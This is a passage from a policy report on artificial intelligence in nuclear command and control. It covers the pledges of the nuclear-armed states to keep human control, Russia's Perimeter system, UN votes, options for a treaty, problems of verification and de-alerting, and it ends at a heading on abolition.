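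Defenders of sole authority can reply that giving a second person a veto makes retaliation less certain. If each leader had a 95% chance of being reachable during an attack, both would be reachable only about 90% of the time, and an enemy might try to kill one of them first. Governments could largely solve this by naming several deputies, any one of whom could give the second approval. With three deputies, the chance of reaching the president and at least one deputy would rise to almost 95%, as long as one attack could not cut them all off at once.

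AI might also help leaders notice their own mistakes. Probasco suggested giving military planners ten or more models, each producing scenarios that challenge the planners' assumptions, because a single model that sounded objective could dominate the discussion. The models might share blind spots, and a president with ten minutes could not read ten sets of scenarios. The idea is better suited to peacetime, when officers have time to dispute the scenarios and change the war plans before a president has to choose from them.

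## What have nuclear-armed states promised about AI and launch decisions?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will control decisions about their nuclear weapons. Their statements cover different parts of the launch process, and none creates an international legal obligation.

The idea of a shared pledge goes back at least to 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress had set up, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a survey of official statements that the association last reviewed in July 2026, includes this recommendation. It reports that there is now a "broad but loose consensus" on keeping a human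 in the loop, but that governments have not agreed on a definition and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

Under a 2012 US Defense Department definition for weapons in general, a person "in the loop" must both select the target and authorise the attack. A weapon with a person "on the loop" can act without approval, though the person can stop it. A government that promises only "human control" could arguably mean either. The difference matters greatly for nuclear weapons, because an officer on the loop would have to notice a mistaken launch and cancel it before the missile left.

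| State | Main statement on human control | Form | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | May 2026: a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions | national report to the NPT conference; a 2024 law covers execution only | no definition of "in the loop" for warning and advice |
| United Kingdom | 2022: "human political control" at all times; human control of all actions critical to a decision | defence AI strategy; joint working paper | the government decides which actions are "critical" |
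| France | 2022, recalled in 2026: the same joint pledge | joint working paper; national report | the same |
| China | November 2024: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | statement with the US president | nothing on warning or advice |
| Russia | 2026: human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" | national report | nothing specific on launch; Perimeter |
| India | February 2026: decisions will stay under human control | speech | no detail |
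| Pakistan | support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on use | written statement to the UN; summit document | little on its own forces |
| Israel | none known | none | does not acknowledge its arsenal |
| North Korea | none known on AI | a 2022 law on nuclear forces | the law provides for an "automatic" strike |

### The joint pledge of 2022

The United States, the United Kingdom and France made what is still the most demanding commitment in August 2022, in a working paper for that year's NPT review conference. They promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" a launch decision, which covers everything from warning and advice to the work of the launch crews.

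The three governments did not publish a list of the actions they meant by "critical", which weakens the commitment. A government could decide that software that discards doubtful sensor data is a routine filter and let it run unsupervised.

Two months earlier, the British government had promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy that, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The word "political" makes clear, as the joint paper does not, that an officer's approval would not be enough. In 2024 Britain endorsed the joint wording again at an international summit, and has given no sign of withdrawing it.

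France restated the 2022 commitment in its national report for the 2026 review conference, under the heading "Control over nuclear weapons and decision of use".

The United States has kept its promise under two administrations, but the two versions are not equivalent. President Joe Biden's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration told the NPT conference in May 2026 that it would retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. The new wording drops the troublesome word "critical", which makes it sound stricter, but it also drops "all actions". The old text required a person at each critical step, while a lawyer could read the new one as requiring a person only somewhere in the process,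 which the president's own role would already satisfy. The administration probably intended no change, since it presented the text as existing policy.

### American law

Congress has legislated on the subject once, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. It makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to execute a presidential decision on nuclear weapons. A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so a system that launched unless somebody objected would go against the policy.

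This is the only pledge by any of the seven states that the survey traces to legislation, and it is one of the narrowest. It covers how a decision is carried out but not the information behind it, and Congress wrote it as a statement of policy, not a ban. In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others had introduced a stricter proposal, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have denied federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous system that was not under meaningful human control. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

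### The US–China statement

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This commitment was new mainly for China. Eight months earlier, Fei Su of SIPRI had told a panel in Vienna that official Chinese statements stressed human control of military AI but did not mention nuclear weapons. Her remarks are recorded in *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), a summary by VCDNP, the research centre that co-hosted the panel.

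The two presidents referred only to the decision itself, not to anything before or after it. China has therefore promised less than the three Western powers, and its pledge would allow an AI system to produce the warning and rank the responses. The European Leadership Network commentary calls the statement an encouraging precedent but notes that it did not define how the commitment should work in practice. In War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a pledge, called it a valuable first step but said much work remained.

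Neither government has disowned the sentence, and the Trump administration's 2026 report goes further than the American half of it. China's white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, is less specific. It calls for human beings to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to stay under human control. Ultimate responsibility is the weaker condition, because a commander can be responsible for a decision that a machine made. The passage is also about weapons in general, so China's clearest commitment on nuclear weapons is still the one sentence it agreed with a US president who has since left office.

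The dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin promised at Shenzhen would be an obvious place to renew it and add Russia.

### Russia and Perimeter

Russia was the last of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to say anything specific about its nuclear forces. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, reported that Russia had made no statement like the others, although Russian experts agreed that human judgement should remain central. The Russian government made such a statement in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference. According to an unofficial translation, Russia ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders.

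That wording is broad and loose. The passage that the Arms Control Association quotes does not mention AI, and a "decisive role" for people leaves room for machines to have other roles. The looseness seems deliberate. Commenting on a UN resolution on military AI, Russia accepted human control as "an important constraint" on weapons that use AI and said that a human decision-maker bears responsibility for using force. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar phrases about human judgement, reliability and explainability into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection is correct, as the Assembly's participants found when they tried to define "meaningful human control" themselves, though it also suits a government that wants to avoid restrictions.

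The hardest test of Russia's statement is Perimeter, a Soviet command system that entered service in 1985 and that Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". Soviet planners feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill everyone who could order retaliation. They considered a fully automatic system but rejected it and built a semi-automatic one, which Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, later described.

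1. During a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for evidence of nuclear explosions on the country's territory, such as flashes of light, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. If they detect explosions, the system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. If the crew decides to retaliate, it fires command rockets, which cross the country and transmit launch orders by radio to the missiles that have survived.

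In this form, Perimeter would comply with the Rome Declaration's rule, because the crew makes the final decision. But the crew would be in a worse position than a president to make it. The crew would know that the sensors had reported explosions and that nobody in Moscow was answering, but might have no way to learn who had attacked or whether a surviving leader wanted to stop the war. Russia's promise of oversight by its highest leaders is also hard to reconcile with a system designed to operate after they are dead, since their only oversight would be having switched it on.

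Yarynich defended the design as a restraint, arguing that leaders who know retaliation is certain have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning and can wait to see whether any warheads land. The argument has some merit, because fear of losing the command system is one of the main pressures to fire early. But the design restrains leaders only if they trust Perimeter and it never mistakes something else for an attack.

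Britain deals with the same problem without sensors. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters for the commanders of the missile submarines to open if an attack has destroyed the government. A person has made that decision too, but months or years in advance and without knowing anything about the war.

How Perimeter works today is secret. Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based missile force, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that the system existed and was on duty. Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in July 2025 during a public quarrel with Trump. Neither remark shows whether a crew still makes the final decision. Removing the crew might take only a modest technical change, which other countries would be unlikely to notice.

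### India and Pakistan

In February 2026, India's Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament, the main UN-linked forum for arms negotiations, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This wording is broader than a promise covering only decisions to use the weapons, and could include moving warheads or raising alert levels. Misri was speaking for the government, so the commitment is official, but it has no detail about warning or advice.

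Pakistan has stated its position mostly by supporting wording that others wrote. In a written statement to the UN, it noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, called this "a principle Pakistan supports", and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon states" means only the five recognised powers, so Pakistan may have been asking them for a promise without clearly including itself. Pakistan also endorsed a 2024 summit document with the same language as the Western joint pledge, which is better evidence that it accepts the principle for its own forces.

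The two statements come close to a mutual commitment, although neither government has proposed making it one.

### Israel and North Korea

The Arms Control Association's survey has no entry for either country. Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it can't easily promise how it would decide to use them. Its silence is therefore weak evidence about its procedures.

North Korea has made no known statement about AI in its nuclear forces. A law it adopted in September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole power over nuclear decisions. But if an enemy attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance.

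"Automatically" in North Korea's law may mean that officers should fire without waiting for further orders, not that a machine would launch the weapons. The country is not known to have the dense network of sensors that an automatic launcher would need. Even so, it is the only one of the nine nuclear-armed states to have put the word in a published law, and its rule goes against the direction of every other statement. An enemy strike aimed only at a radar or a communications post could trigger the rule.

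### What these states are doing with AI

Saltini notes that armed forces were already automating parts of nuclear command during the Cold War. They used rule-based programs, which follow fixed instructions, for the logistics of launch orders, for targeting and guiding missiles, and for parts of early warning. These programs are predictable but become unreliable in situations their rules don't cover. The systems governments are now considering use deep learning, in which a program finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules written by people.

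The United States discloses more than any other nuclear-armed state, though still little. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that the military was considering "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for modernising its nuclear command system. He expected AI to automate data collection and processing and to speed up data sharing with allies, and he wanted to keep a human in the loop. Neither his statement nor the command's March 2026 description of AI as "integral" identifies a specific AI program now used in missile warning.

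For the others, most of the evidence comes from outside experts, and much of it dates from early 2024. The specialists on the VCDNP panel gave these accounts:

- **United Kingdom.** The government sees AI as an aid to decisions and to understanding a situation. It has said that it does not want fully autonomous decision-making, but it also does not want adversaries to gain an advantage.
- **France.** Officials considered the technology too young to judge. French think tanks agreed that France should keep it out of nuclear command.
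- **China.** Since 2017 Chinese authors have published much more on AI for early warning, targeting, support for decisions and autonomous nuclear strikes. Chinese experts nevertheless agree that AI should have a supporting role. Articles by researchers do not show what the armed forces have bought.
- **Russia.** Interest was growing in AI for the daily maintenance and security of nuclear forces. Early-warning systems may use automated processes, but people remain part of the decision.

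All four panellists thought that the five recognised nuclear powers consider full automation of nuclear command inconceivable, and said that each state interprets "human in the loop" differently.

AI is therefore likely to be used before the launch decision. Saltini lists checking possible missile launches before anyone informs the leadership, spotting launch preparations in satellite images, telling one type of attack from another, and evaluating possible responses. The first of these could determine whether a leader hears of a warning. She also writes that more capable models tend to be harder to interpret, and that making them easier to interpret reduces their performance somewhat. This trade-off makes the Western promise about "informing" hard to keep, because a military that chooses the most accurate detector may get one whose alarms its crews cannot explain.

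States could also adopt AI because they think their rivals have. The promises do little to prevent this, since a government's pledge to keep human control of its own launches does not cover how closely it will track an opponent's missiles. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) divides its assessment of the risks into three areas: nuclear command itself, the ability to retaliate after an attack, and non-nuclear weapons that use AI. All seven pledges belong to the first area.

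### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. The resolution "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect and to tell other governments voluntarily how they carry them out, as far as national security allows.

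The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The opponents were six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China must therefore have abstained, as must India and Pakistan if "nuclear-weapon state" here means all nine countries with nuclear weapons.

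So the governments that had promised the most voted against a resolution calling for something very similar. It even notes the British and French commitment, quoting the 2022 language, and the US–China statement.

The UN's summary gives no reasons for the votes. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American explanation, but it concerned a broader resolution on military AI that passed on the same day. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but in 2025 it objected that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology.

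Russia, Israel and North Korea also opposed the broader resolution, which passed by 167 votes to 5. Britain and France did not, so they evidently objected to the nuclear resolution in particular. Its scope may have been one reason. Their 2022 pledge covers actions critical to a decision, while the nuclear resolution covers entire systems, including communications, where much harmless switching and routing is automatic. Another reason may have been its request that they publish how they put human control into practice. A government could object to either point and still mean what it said in 2022. Russia's dislike of undefined terms would apply too, since the nuclear resolution does not define "human control and oversight". These reasons are inferred from the texts, and secrecy may have mattered more than any of them.

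The resolution put the subject back on the General Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. It is unclear whether states then voted on a new text about nuclear command.

Talks on military AI in general have moved a little further. UN members and campaign groups discussed the subject in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, in what *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes as the first such meeting under UN auspices. In October the UN was launching another initiative on military AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), but neither this nor the Geneva meeting was a negotiation on nuclear command.

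On 4 December 2026, at the end of their first review conference, the members of the TPNW called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about adding AI to command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, as 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports. Almost 150 countries attended, including signatories and observers.

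### The NPT conference and the REAIM summits

The 2026 NPT review conference produced no joint statement or commitment on AI. The newest pledges by the United States, Russia and France are in their national reports. Agreement on even the weakest existing wording would have given 191 countries a common text to build on. The five recognised nuclear powers could still agree on a text among themselves, since they have a standing forum for nuclear matters.

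The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which are voluntary and open to governments, companies and researchers, have come closest to producing a shared text on AI and nuclear weapons. The *Blueprint for Action* from the 2024 summit in South Korea called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement in the actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan endorsed the non-binding blueprint, but China did not. Pakistan's endorsement extended the Western formula to a nuclear-armed state outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

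Support shrank at the next summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration on military AI. Britain and France were among them, but the United States and China were not. The United States had also opposed the UN resolutions a few months earlier, but it did not withdraw its nuclear pledge, which the administration repeated in May. It seems willing to promise human control on its own but increasingly unwilling to do so in a document written with other countries.

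The first version of a US declaration on responsible military AI, published in February 2023, included the nuclear pledge. The US government removed the pledge from the version it opened to other countries that November.

### How the promises compare with the declaration

The Rome Declaration's rule against automated final decisions adds almost nothing to what the United States, the United Kingdom and France have already promised, since their promises also cover earlier steps in the process. China and India have accepted roughly the same rule, and Russia and Pakistan have come close to accepting it. The rule would make the most difference in North Korea, if "automatically" ever came to mean "by machine", and in Russia, if Perimeter ever operated without its crew.

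The declaration's rule is stronger than the American statute in one respect, because it covers any automated system and not just AI. Neither Perimeter nor any likely North Korean automated launch system would need modern AI, so a promise limited to AI might not cover them. The 2025 UN resolution also avoids this gap by covering all command systems and mentioning AI as an example.

The proposed treaty against "reckless integration" goes much further than the rule. It would give legal force to statements that a new government can now change or drop, and it would apply to states that have promised nothing. It would also rely on the phrase "meaningful human control", which Pakistan supports and Russia has specifically asked to keep out of international agreements. The United States has objected even to non-binding global rules on military AI.

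None of the seven states has promised to give its leader more time to decide on a launch. A president could approve a strike four minutes after a false alarm without breaking any of these pledges about the final decision, as long as a person had also checked the alarm. The participants in Rome did ask for more time, but in their principle on disarmament, which has no counterpart in the states' pledges on AI.

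## Could a treaty limit AI in nuclear command systems?

Governments could probably agree on a treaty that bans letting machines launch nuclear weapons, because most nuclear-armed states already say that people will make that decision. A treaty limiting AI in the warnings and advice that precede the decision would reduce the danger more but would be much harder to negotiate and verify. The Rome Declaration does not specify which of these uses of AI it means by "reckless integration."

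### Three ways to write the treaty

Drafters could ban automated launch, ban AI from a list of functions, or set standards of human control that every command system must meet.

| Design | What it would stop | What it would leave alone | Likely support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on automated launch | a machine that fires without a person's order | AI in warning and advice | widest, at least in principle |
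| Ban by function | for example, AI that selects targets | any use not on the list | weak among nuclear-armed states |
| Standards of human control | systems whose users cannot check or reject the output | systems that a government wrongly certifies as safe | Western powers in principle; Russia rejects the usual terms |

Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an achievable near-term goal, partly because no state is thought to operate one yet. The ban would have to define "autonomous" as more than flying without a pilot, because every ballistic missile steers itself after launch. Russia's Poseidon, an underwater drone reportedly meant to carry a nuclear warhead, is a harder case. If an officer orders it to destroy a port, a person has made the decision, however long the drone takes to arrive, but a machine makes the decision if the drone patrols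 the ocean and attacks when it loses contact with its base.

A treaty could require a person to order each strike after the event that prompted it. Switching on an automatic launcher in advance would then not count as an order. The rule would still allow Britain's sealed letters, because a submarine commander acts on them after an attack, and it would allow Perimeter as long as its crew decides whether to launch. Su and colleagues add that the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. Otherwise a state could call its nuclear-capable drone conventional. But the wider ban would also cover ordinary military drones, which would reduce support for the treaty.

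The political signs for a ban on AI launch decisions are fairly good. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that such a ban would win more agreement than a general ban on nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is one side's spoken account rather than a written agreement. Russia's missile commander, Sergei Karakaev, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in a nuclear decision was "currently impractical", which leaves room for a later change of position.

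Some resistance comes from countries without nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, officials from these countries worried that a rule about human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate, and the United States dropped the nuclear pledge from its 2023 declaration on military AI for this reason. A treaty could address this concern by copying the UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution, which calls for human control only "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

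A ban on specific functions, such as Kimball's proposal to keep AI out of target selection, would do more, because it would rule out the ranked list of strikes that might steer a hurried president. But drafters would have to separate harmful uses from helpful ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) describes benefits in planning and in predictive maintenance (forecasting when equipment will fail). Planning would be harder to exempt than maintenance, because the program that schedules a bomber's refuelling may also help choose its targets.

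Kimball also warned that the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems. Once both use the same software, a ban on AI in nuclear targeting would either extend to conventional war, where armed forces already depend on AI, or exempt the shared software and leave much of the problem unaddressed. Su and colleagues doubt that states would accept blanket bans on anything that might give them an advantage.

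One possible compromise is a two-tier treaty like the one discussed in the long-running talks on autonomous weapons. SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* describes growing support in those talks for prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest. A nuclear version could prohibit automated launch and regulate the use of AI for warning and advice. The states in those talks still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier, and they would surely disagree about warning software too.

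Standards of human control have the advantage of covering programs that nobody has invented yet. But launch on warning leaves a leader too little time to exercise that control, so a strict standard would amount to a ban on that posture. Su and colleagues find that states that have it seem to be holding to it more firmly. Those states would probably sign only a standard that did not require enough time to decide, which is the condition that matters most in a crisis.

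### Why verification is hard

Missiles are large, slow to build and difficult to hide. Satellites can photograph silos, and New START let each side carry out up to 18 inspections a year. A state that wanted to cheat on a large scale would need factories, crews and years, but a technician might need only a few minutes to break a limit on software.

Suppose foreign inspectors visit a warning centre to confirm that its AI cannot send a launch order.

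1. The hosts show them the program, and the inspectors record its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. The fingerprint lets them recognise the same program next year. It doesn't reveal whether a different version runs in another bunker, or whether technicians will load one as soon as the inspectors leave.
3. To learn how the program behaves, the inspectors have to test it. Reading the code of a deep-learning system explains little, because its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers that it learned from data.
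4. The tests reveal which signals the program treats as an attack and which it ignores. An enemy could use that knowledge to hide a real attack or stage a false one.

An honest government therefore has good reason to stop the inspection at the third step. Its rivals could not tell its refusal from that of a government that was cheating.

The number of systems would also make inspection hard. The United States alone has about 250 nuclear command and control systems. At 18 visits a year, inspectors would need almost 14 years to see each one once, and the military could replace the software many times between visits.

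*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) points out that nuclear inspectors have also had to protect secrets, outwit well-funded cheats and track civilian items with military uses across whole countries. It predicts that AI treaties will involve checks on companies as well as governments. It also argues that states would not accept checks on AI as intrusive or costly as nuclear ones, because they gave AI security a low priority at the time, though that might change. A higher priority would not help much with command systems, which are among the things governments guard most closely.

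Commercial AI would further complicate a treaty because a company that sells a general-purpose model may not know every place where a military customer installs it. OpenAI's Jason Pruet was on the Assembly panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems with Kimball.

### What states could still check

Inspectors could verify hardware more easily than software. They could confirm that an officer must close a switch by hand before a warning computer can send a signal to a launch transmitter, without learning how the computer recognises missiles. Such a switch is one example of the interlocks that Pugwash's workshop suggested. Permissive action links, the code locks that stop anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation, are a loose precedent. Su and colleagues cite them as an example of past cooperation among nuclear-armed states.

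Such a visit would show that a safeguard exists. It could not show that there is no hidden way round it.

Exercises provide a different kind of evidence. Armed forces tend to train as they expect to fight, so foreign observers who repeatedly watched officers question a warning before passing it on would have some reason to think the procedure was real. Observers could therefore see at least part of a standard of human control in practice. But an automatic launcher needs no crew and might never appear in an exercise, so the launch ban may be the hardest design to verify, even though it is the easiest to agree on.

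States could also exchange written doctrine. A later article, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), proposed that military officials should have to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits of their safeguards. The auditors would need security clearances, so in practice they would probably be citizens of the country they audited, and rivals would have to trust their findings. The reports would still be useful because they would give foreign intelligence services specific statements to check against other sources, and a government would be more embarrassed to be caught in a false statement than to have said nothing.

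*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that bans on particular military uses of AI could succeed if they fit each party's incentives and states develop suitable ways to verify compliance. A ban on automated launch seems much closer to meeting the first condition than the second.

### Treaties that went ahead without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

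The United States had already given up its offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly enlarged its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Diplomats then spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose secrets of its biological defence work and its companies. A government could raise the same two objections to inspections of its nuclear command systems.

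The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has worked better. It forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, and no state is known to have done so, although nobody inspects satellites before launch. The Soviet Union did find a loophole by building a missile whose warhead would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circle. The US government accepted that testing it did not break the treaty. A rule about the "final decision" to launch leaves room for similar loopholes. *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War* (2025), by former ministers, generals and diplomats in the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, warns that even the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit now appears to be at risk.

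The most likely reason for the difference is that few governments wanted bombs in orbit, since ground-based missiles were cheaper and more accurate, whereas Soviet planners wanted biological weapons. An unverified treaty seems to hold mainly where states have little desire to break it. Most leaders don't want to let a machine launch their weapons, so a ban on that could hold as the space treaty has. Warning and targeting software is useful and easy to hide, so the biological weapons treaty is a closer precedent for limits on it.

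A third agreement dealt with software. In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither side could check whether the other had changed its targets. The agreement was a gesture of goodwill at a time when relations were friendly, and it is hard to show that it did more.

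### Norm first, or confidence first?

The specialists at the Pugwash workshop thought that states should agree early on basic rules, including a ban on leaving the final decision on a nuclear strike to AI, even if the rules are hard to verify. They did not expect one treaty to be enough and preferred several layers of rules, from binding prohibitions to export controls and industry codes. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) similarly combines a prohibition with voluntary national measures and a high-level political declaration.

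An early norm is useful even if nobody can verify compliance. An official asked to approve an automatic launcher could object that it is illegal, and a defector or whistleblower would have a breach to report. But insiders may not expose a breach, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme, which had many insiders and stayed officially secret for two decades.

In the European Leadership Network commentary, Nikita Gryazin gives priority to confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or launch notices, which make it harder to misread an opponent but do not limit weapons. He thinks a treaty deserves serious consideration but will take time, and that these measures can proceed in parallel and establish habits a treaty could later build on. He and the Pugwash group differ mainly about where diplomats should put their effort this year.

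His model is the Vienna Document of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia, the United States and nearly all of Europe. Under it, states exchange information about their forces, announce large exercises in advance and consult when tensions rise. An AI version could begin with states voluntarily exchanging information about human control, giving notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agreeing on a procedure for AI incidents.

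The Vienna Document has a mixed record. It requires 42 days' notice of exercises above a certain size, normally 9,000 troops, but exempts exercises called without advance warning to the troops involved. In February 2022 Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops massing near the border. Russia did not answer, and invaded within two weeks. Such measures cannot restrain a government that has decided to attack, but they can help when both governments want to avoid a war, as in a false alarm. An AI version would also need a threshold for giving notice, and nobody has proposed one.

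There has been some progress on hotlines. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Su and colleagues think a hotline for AI incidents could be particularly relevant for India and Pakistan.

They also recommend rules for behaviour, modelled on two agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea told crews how to act when their ships met, rather than limiting the ships themselves. An AI equivalent might set rules for autonomous vessels that come near another country's missile submarines. The Pugwash workshop went further and suggested agreements not to attack nuclear command systems. It would be harder to persuade a country at war with a nuclear power to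 accept this. Ukrainian drones with AI guidance have damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers, and Ukraine would be unlikely to agree to spare bombers that also fire conventional missiles at its cities.

### De-alerting

Of the measures Gryazin recommends, de-alerting would do the most to relieve the shortage of time. A state can de-alert its missiles by storing the warheads separately, removing a part the missile needs, or lengthening the launch procedure. If land-based missiles took two hours to prepare, a warning of an attack due in 30 minutes would prove true or false long before anyone could launch them, so the president would gain nothing by deciding in ten minutes. De-alerting would work whether the false alarm came from an AI system, a broken chip or a flock of birds.

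The usual objection is that de-alerting could make a crisis worse. If both sides began putting warheads back on their missiles, each would see the other doing so, and the one that finished first might be tempted to strike. Missiles that need two hours to prepare are also easier to destroy before launch. Submarines at sea reduce both dangers because they could still retaliate. A country that relied mostly on silos would have more reason to refuse de-alerting.

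De-alerting is easier to check than software because inspectors can see whether a warhead is on a missile. States have also done it without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 older missiles off alert, and within ten days Mikhail Gorbachev did the same with about 500 Soviet missiles. The American missiles were due for retirement anyway, so the United States gave up little by taking them off alert.

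Fail-safe reviews avoid negotiation altogether, but a review that nobody else sees does little to reassure a rival.

Governments still lack a detailed list of technical measures to negotiate over. The Arms Control Association and its partners hope to supply one through the Firebreaks project. They plan to draw up a set of policies, test them for American conditions in tabletop exercises, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the policies would work there. Because the American tests come first, the first proposals may suit the American command system better than the Russian or Chinese one. The partners do not appear to have published any results yet.

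### Would a narrow ban forbid only what nobody intends?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary published the month before the Assembly, calls measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic". It argues that no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to AI, least of all an authoritarian one. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It adds that armed forces have little need for AI in these decisions because they choose most nuclear targets in advance.

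Much of this argument is convincing when the leader is alive and in touch with the armed forces. But the main historical reason to automate a launch was fear that an enemy would kill the leaders first. Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system for that situation, and North Korea's law orders an "automatic" strike in a similar one. Leaders who trust their own judgement could still want such a system in case they are killed. The Chinese figures are also weak evidence, because a military would probably not advertise for help with its most secret system.

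Governments give up little by signing a ban on something none of them plans to do. The ban might also reassure a government that would otherwise automate because it suspected its rival of doing so, but the reassurance would be limited without verification.

The sceptics' stronger argument is that a narrow ban could use up scarce diplomatic effort and leave the likelier dangers unaddressed. Supporters of wider controls partly agree. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* argues that software which advises commanders creates its own risks of escalation, which the main international efforts do not adequately address. But this is a reason to supplement a launch ban with rules on warning and advice, not to drop the ban.

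AI Frontiers favours regulating hypersonic weapons instead, since they can manoeuvre around radars, leaving leaders less time to respond. Limits on these weapons would be easier to verify because other countries can detect flight tests. But the limits alone would not solve the problem of time, because satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches a hypersonic glider, and an ordinary missile from a nearby submarine already leaves a president only minutes.

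## Should the answer be to eliminate nuclear weapons?

Emelia Probasco of CSET reported "substantial disagreements" at the Assembly between participants who wanted to prevent the use of nuclear weapons and those who wanted to eliminate them. Principle 6 of the Rome Declaration addresses both positions, calling for verifiable and irreversible elimination as well as steps to make existing arsenals less dangerous.

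### The case for abolition

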